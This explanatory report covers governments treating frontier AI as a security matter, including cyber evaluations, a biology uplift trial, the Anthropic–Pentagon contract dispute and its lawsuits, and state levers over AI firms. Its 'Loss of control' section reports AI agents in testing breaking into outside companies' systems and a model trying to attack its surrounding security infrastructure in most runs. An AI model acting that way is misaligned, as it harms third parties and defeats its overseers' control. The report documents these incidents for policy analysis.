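# AI as a National-Security Competition: Government Adoption, State Control and the National Laboratory Proposal

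## What changes when AI is treated as a matter of national security

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sell them on the open market. Since about 2023, governments, especially the American one, have come to see these systems as security assets that they want for their own armed forces and want to keep from rivals. Some officials and analysts want the state to go further by inspecting models before release, or by building them itself in an institution like the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. This shift changes who pays for AI and who controls it, and it is based on several claims about danger, some much better supported than others.

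A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. In 2026 these are large language models. Developers train them to predict text, using enormous collections of writing and code, and then train them further to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. A model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, is called an agent.

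Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips that run for months in data centres. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Policymakers began using it as a measure early on. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted at the time was more than any model had used. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some companies publish the weights of their models, known as "open-weight" models, for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access.

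The American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT series, including a 2026 model called Astra; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also train large models. Chinese competitors include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

### Two kinds of competition

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. In their pure forms, the races differ in five ways.

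| | Commercial competition | Security competition |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors and customers | Taxpayers, through budgets and contracts |
| Who the customer is | Businesses, software developers, the public | Armed forces, intelligence agencies, allied governments |
| Who decides on release | The company | The state, or the company with the state's permission |
| What stays secret | Methods and weights, from rival firms | Methods, weights and capabilities, from rival states and often from the public |
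| What counts as winning | Revenue and market share | A lead over a rival state |

In 2026, AI is treated partly as a commercial matter and partly as one of national security, but its funding is still largely commercial. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. A government that pays for so little of this has to influence companies mainly through law and the terms of its contracts.

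Having the government as a customer has already led to one serious dispute. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described it in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a March 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. In June 2024 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense signed a contract for the use of Claude in classified work, with limits on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that select and kill people with no human involved. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept those limits. That autumn a senior official decided that they were too onerous and tried to renegotiate. Anthropic held to the two limits, and the department, by then renamed the Department of War, designated Anthropic's product a supply chain risk, a label that Mounk said usually goes to companies such as Huawei. An ordinary customer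 who dislikes a supplier's terms buys elsewhere, but the department could also tell its other contractors to avoid the supplier.

Companies still make most release decisions, even for models they call dangerous. OpenAI wrote the danger threshold for Astra, ran the tests, judged its own safeguards sufficient and chose who would get the most advanced functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards could slow or stop paying customers' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. The main exception to company discretion came on 12 June 2026, when an export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to *Mythos Storm and the Coming Convergence Vector* on Drishtikone, a commentator's blog.

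AI companies became secretive before AI was treated as a matter of national security. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published findings in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with compute and data. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), cite both cases and observe that much of the best information now stays inside companies, which have no legal duty to disclose most of it. They want firms to publish more, except about breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about, and suggest that some sensitive material should go to the US government alone. When a company hides its methods from competitors, its own government does not see them either, whereas secrecy for national security gives the government access but excludes the public and foreign researchers.

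Commercial leadership is measured by sales and changes hands often. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece of November 2026, cites this turnover as a reason to doubt that any company will dominate permanently. When AI is treated as a matter of national security, success is measured by a country's position relative to a rival state. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers came to see themselves in a race with China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It cites Axios reporters who wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior staff "came back to China". The idea survived the change of president. In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in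 Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) concludes that an administration that treats technological primacy as a security imperative can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

### Offensive cyber capability

Governments give four main reasons for treating AI as a matter of national security: it can attack computer networks, it may help people make biological weapons, it may give one state a military advantage over another, and its makers may lose control of it. This view has support in both American parties. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough*, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other party wrote that AI "poses immediate risks to national security".

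The best evidence for that claim concerns cyberattacks, and much of it comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles that each test a single break-in skill. No model could solve any of these puzzles before April 2025.

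A few weeks later Anthropic gave the institute a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts each, part of the increase from three to six may be luck, and the completion of Cooling Tower is perhaps the better sign of progress. The improvement came between product launches, which is awkward for governments because an inspection at release would have missed it.

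In the same post, AISI estimates how long a task the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The measure is close to its limit, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

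The simulations are limited evidence about real attacks because the networks have no active defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but declines to say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

OpenAI has tested Astra on harder targets. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" capability, a level defined in its own safety policy. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it did, making Astra the first model to which the company had assigned that level. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks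 on them without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish. In expert-led assessments, Astra built an attack that began with a browser opening a file and ended with commands running on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

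OpenAI set this threshold and judged its own model against it, and some of the published benchmark results come from a configuration restricted to security professionals, which allows more than the version ordinary customers get. Still, the rating delayed a flagship product, which is some reason to believe it, although a frightening rating also serves as publicity. Together with the British results, the rating is strong evidence that frontier models are now useful to attackers. How much harm follows depends on how quickly defenders use the same tools.

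### Biological weapons

The biological worry is that a model could coach an untrained person through work that used to require years of practice. Models score well on written biology tests, often better than experts, but growing cells and assembling DNA also take manual skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

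Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks (39 sessions of four hours) in a fully equipped facility. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half had only the ordinary internet, while the other half also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

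The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, which is not a significant difference (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the fact, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

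Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also does not show how much AI would help a trained microbiologist or a state weapons programme. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations behind those of late 2026. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that chatbots of that period could turn a novice into a virologist. Because the experiment did not show that effect, a government that cites biological weapons today is relying on the trend in written tests and the size of the possible harm.

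### Military advantage over a rival state

Armed forces' use of frontier models is well established. Ball describes the 2024 Anthropic contract as including intelligence analysis and active combat operations. *AI and the national security calculus*, a newspaper opinion piece of March 2026, says the US military reportedly used models from Anthropic and other American companies in its attacks on Iran to shorten the time from identifying a target, through legal approval, to striking it. This report is second-hand, and using the models does not necessarily mean gaining an advantage from them. Public measurements of the military gain, comparable to AISI's work on cyberattack, are hard to find.

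The more ambitious argument is that a country must reach AGI first because whoever does would gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military one. This argument depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Brookings finds that American models are clearly ahead on most benchmarks and that Chinese developers are short of chips. Mint's columnist puts Chinese models a few months behind the leading US ones and doubts that they will fall much further back without tighter chip controls. A few months is little time for an army to retrain its people and replace its equipment, but it may be enough for a cyber operation, because an attacker can use a new capability as soon as it exists. The military argument is therefore most persuasive where it overlaps with the cyber one.

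### Loss of control

Until 2026 this reason rested largely on theory and small experiments. In July of that year, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym when the agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, judging its own failure, later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

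Hendrix noted in October 2026 that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on third parties' systems over the preceding months.

In response, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held its large runs back for longer, restarting the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and the early evidence on Astra as grounds for stronger containment. The company also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the original one, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure when it could not solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence about failures nobody has yet seen.

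These episodes are much less serious than a system escaping permanently and pursuing its own aims. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test and went after a target outside it. The Hugging Face case shows that models can break into an outsider's systems while their developer is only testing them. Loss of control also differs from the other reasons. Cyberattack, biological weapons and military rivalry all give a government grounds to keep models away from other people, but loss of control is a danger from models that its own companies hold, and a longer lead over China does not reduce it.

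### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Washington has misunderstood what it is competing for. His paper for the think tank RAND, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), argues that countries are in a "diffusion marathon", in which they spend decades spreading AI through their economies, rather than a sprint that the first country to build AGI wins within a few years.

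The argument relies on AI being what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that almost every industry can use, such as electricity. Such technologies raise productivity throughout the economy, which sustains growth, and decades of growth pay for military power. But the gains come late, because they depend on other inventions and on people who know how to use them. Ding's main example, in a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), is electrification. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely than any other country, and even there the boost to productivity appeared only four decades after the first dynamo. He argues for looking past the leading companies and universities and asking whether a small business in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, can use what they produce.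 He had told Wang, in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (April 2025), that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were not necessarily the countries that monopolised the inventions.

If Ding is right, some security measures could weaken the country that adopts them. Restricting who may use a model slows its spread at home. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that restricting China's access to chips may push it to develop its own sooner.

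Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his claim concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. The claim is therefore a good reply to the idea of a single finish line, but it is little help in judging whether a model can break into a power company this year.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI could prove as important as electricity but argued that its effects would arrive slowly, through products, habits and regulation. When discussing accidents, they preferred to compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. On misuse, they pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to tell whether it will be used for marketing or to start a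 fraud. The main defences therefore have to be elsewhere, in email filters, secure software and the screening of orders for biological materials.

The journalist Derek Thompson replied in May 2026 that AI's economic effects did look normal so far but its risks did not, and that such risks could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor answered the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By "extraordinary" they mean action that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Their central argument is that AI has no chokepoint like enriched uranium, which allowed states to police nuclear weapons, though at great cost. The basic techniques of AI are common knowledge and open-weight models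 trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restrictions delay access only by months. A government that wants a longer delay has to keep adding restrictions, first licences for new models, then limits on open weights, and perhaps eventually limits on where researchers may travel. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience instead, through rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted testing for hospitals and schools, and better screening of DNA orders. They add that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed people for years, and that defenders gained from having them freely available.

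Both men concede that misuse is a real risk and that attackers can adopt AI faster than banks or hospitals can. They think restricting access might help in the short run, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient work that resilience needs. Their remaining disagreement with the security camp is over how much a few months of delay would help, and whether anyone would use that time to fix vulnerable systems.

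Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed little since. In July 2026 Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he expected the transformation to take decades rather than months or years. An August entry in *At a glance*, the list of essays he keeps with Kapoor, argues that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The biology trial fits their view, because the novices struggled with the hands-on steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to protect us. The summer's break-ins fit it less well. The 2025 essay called catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because a system would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, but the damage at Hugging Face came during testing, before that process had begun.

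### From 2023 to November 2026

The security view entered American policy with the compute-reporting order of October 2023, and Anthropic's contract for classified work followed in June 2024. The Trump administration widened that contract in July 2025 but turned against the company early in 2026. Mythos Preview completed the British network attack in April, the directive on foreign access followed in June, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in July. Members of Congress had begun to respond. Fist and colleagues describe an AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, and a FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In September, Astra received a "Critical" rating, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for moderating the pace of development, Trump refused, and the White House reached a voluntary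 accord with leading technology companies. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in the elections of November 2026. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but overriding a presidential veto would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

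## Governments as buyers and users of frontier AI

Governments mostly buy frontier models that companies have already built for other customers. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), for example, pays for access to Claude and ChatGPT, and the companies adapt their models to its needs. The sums are small relative to a defence budget. Buyer and seller have struggled to agree on what the military may do with a model, and in 2026 that disagreement led to two lawsuits.

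### From commercial product to classified network

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case because the litigation put so much on the public record. Most of the details below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

A company can sell an AI model to the Pentagon directly or through a contractor that builds the model into its own product, and Anthropic did both. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has also had access to Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement directly with Anthropic. The contract was an "other transaction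 agreement" for a prototype, which lets the department pay for experimental work without following most of the ordinary purchasing rules.

Both the company and the product need security approval. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Claude received FedRAMP High status and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the highest certifications for sensitive but unclassified information.

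To put a model on a military system, Anthropic hands it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then run their own tests without Anthropic's supervision, giving the model prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with a baseline and with human responses. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change with use, so an upgrade means installing a newly trained model and testing it again. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

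The contract sets the limits on use. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, all with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. The two original bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, remained, but Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services, which would rule out such bans.

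Daily use differs between classified and unclassified networks. On classified networks, troops use frontier models through software such as Palantir's Maven, which helps them analyse intelligence. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in the Iran conflict and says people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. For unclassified work, the department opened a chat platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and reported more than a million unique users by February 2026. It had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok by the end of August.

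A count of GenAI.mil's unique users includes anyone who has logged in once, so it is a poor measure of how much work people do on the platform. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) interviewed officials who use it. One refuses to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, said they get as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil cannot work inside an email inbox or connect to other programs. That official also said it was impossible to build agents on the platform, although its task force had been training sailors to do so in July.

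A model made for the public can also be a poor fit for official work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners adjusted the agency's access. The government later used the episode in court, though it had seemed minor at the time.

### What the government pays

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend, whereas an obligation is money it has legally committed. When it announced OpenAI's award in June, the department obligated just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling. It may have obligated more since, but the ceilings do not represent income for the companies.

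Civilian agencies pay even less. In August 2025 GSA announced a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year, Google asked 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. These are introductory offers, and the companies presumably hope agencies will pay normal prices once their staff rely on the products. Buying centrally also lets the government remove a product quickly. On 27 February 2026, GSA told agencies that its shared AI service, USAi, would suspend every Anthropic model immediately.

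### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute behind that suspension began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

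The Pentagon answered that a supplier may not set military policy. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael also made a practical complaint, saying that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that when a vendor of critical software reserves control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be sure what the software will do.

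The principle is strong because elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to the public for military decisions. On 26 February, Amodei publicly accepted that the department makes those decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. But the principle justifies no more than rejecting Anthropic's terms. A lawyer for the company told appeals judges in May that the government could simply decline to buy a product that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

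Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

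On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Treasury and the State Department complied within days, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

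OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI says its contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These bans can be consistent with the Pentagon's stand against Anthropic, because a ban that repeats existing law is compatible with "all lawful uses", whereas Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even where the law allowed the use. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed as "safety theater".

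### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, it challenged the wider bans and the designation made under section 3252 of the US military code. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Lawfare explained.

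| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of the risk, in the law's words | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Finding on free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
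| Position in early December 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In its opinion, published as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the court noted that no American company had received the label before. It also noted that under Hegseth's announcement, for example, a firm that used Claude to run its customer-service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

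The government's main technical argument, made in a four-page memo by Michael, was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. By the final ruling in August, the government had backed away from this argument. Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. The California court found that the designation broke the statute, and that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

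The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

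The D.C. Circuit's September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to disrupt its function, and Anthropic argued that Congress used the word to mean sabotage or malicious code. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion that manipulation by Anthropic was a "certainty" because the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant.

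The majority also relied on the refusals at the public-health agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The evidence about the operation is weaker than it may appear. According to the California court, the claim that Anthropic objected began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, nobody at the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA to require malice, as section 3252 does.

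The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The timing fits both accounts, since 27 February was both the deadline for accepting the contract term and the day after Amodei's public statement. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Because that complaint is about the company's public statements, the California court's finding of retaliation is the more convincing account.

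The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could cover every AI company, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to American suppliers whose restrictions hinder the military. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

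The two rulings together still allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says a contractor must remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing. The ban on all business with Anthropic remains blocked, so defence firms may otherwise keep using Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national-security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request, calling the designation a case of "conclusion first and justification later" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens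 Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the request was still pending and the FASCSA designation still applied.

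### Who depends on whom

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was small relative to the company's revenue. It allowed up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it put its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, at $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, the agreement would have brought in about 0.7% of that each year. Sales to the Pentagon through contractors such as Palantir would add something, but Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement, which helps explain why it could refuse the terms.

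Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the agreement's yearly ceiling. The estimate may be high because Anthropic was seeking the court's protection, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with worries about the measures. The government's power over an AI company therefore comes much more from its ability to frighten off other customers than from its own spending.

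The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic for a time. During the six-month phase-out, it kept using a product it had called an unacceptable risk, even while at war. Michael admitted in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By then the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month. Michael told Vincent that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He had a motive to praise the replacements, but the pace of the move suggests that the Pentagon can replace a frontier model in about half a year if rivals offer similar quality.

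That condition is hardest to meet in cybersecurity, where Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models in April. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency (part of the Pentagon) and NASA began deploying Mythos that month, weeks after Trump had ordered every agency to drop Anthropic.

By December a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, was available to approved public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for American government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some of the organisations in an earlier trial had reported, by their own count, at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight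 working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. People who know the systems still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, and Anthropic expects that checking to become the bottleneck.

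## How governments control AI companies without owning them

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic by refusing to buy from it and threatening to make other companies refuse too. Other parts of the American government have stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one, and two of the world's most capable models went offline for everyone, including Americans, for more than two weeks.

The accumulation of such powers is sometimes called soft nationalisation. Shareholders still own the company, but the state gains more and more control over it through laws, contracts and pressure. People who expect this in the United States argue that the government can use separate measures to get the specific things it wants from AI companies, such as early warning of dangerous models and a way to keep them from China, and can add more measures as the danger or the rivalry grows. They think owning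 the companies would add little, and that a takeover would be expensive and legally complicated, partly because firms like Google and Meta have built their frontier models into the rest of their businesses.

Critics answer that this treats AI as an ordinary industry. They argue that a government that expected machines to surpass its best experts within months would probably find the money and legal arguments for a takeover. Those who predict soft nationalisation largely accept this, but they expect years of partial measures first, because politicians respond to present threats and change their minds slowly. If those measures worked, the government might never go further.

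### Five levers

The American government has at least five ways to influence a frontier developer, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | Legal basis | Trigger | What it compels | Use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | None | A request from the White House | Nothing enforceable | Promises in 2023; White House accord of 29 September 2026 |
| Pre-release review | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | A model passes a secret threshold of cyber capability | Nothing; developers may offer early access | Developers already give the government early access |
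| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department sees a risk to national security | A licence before any foreign person gets the technology | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Law of 1950 | The president invokes the needs of national defence | Priority for government orders; disclosure of information | Reporting rule of 2023; threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
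| Secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | A patent application that an agency considers harmful to publish | Silence about the invention, and no patent while the order lasts | No publicly known case |

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily promised the Biden administration to have outsiders test their models before release. The accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A company that breaks such a promise risks bad publicity, and it also has to consider how the government might then use its other powers.

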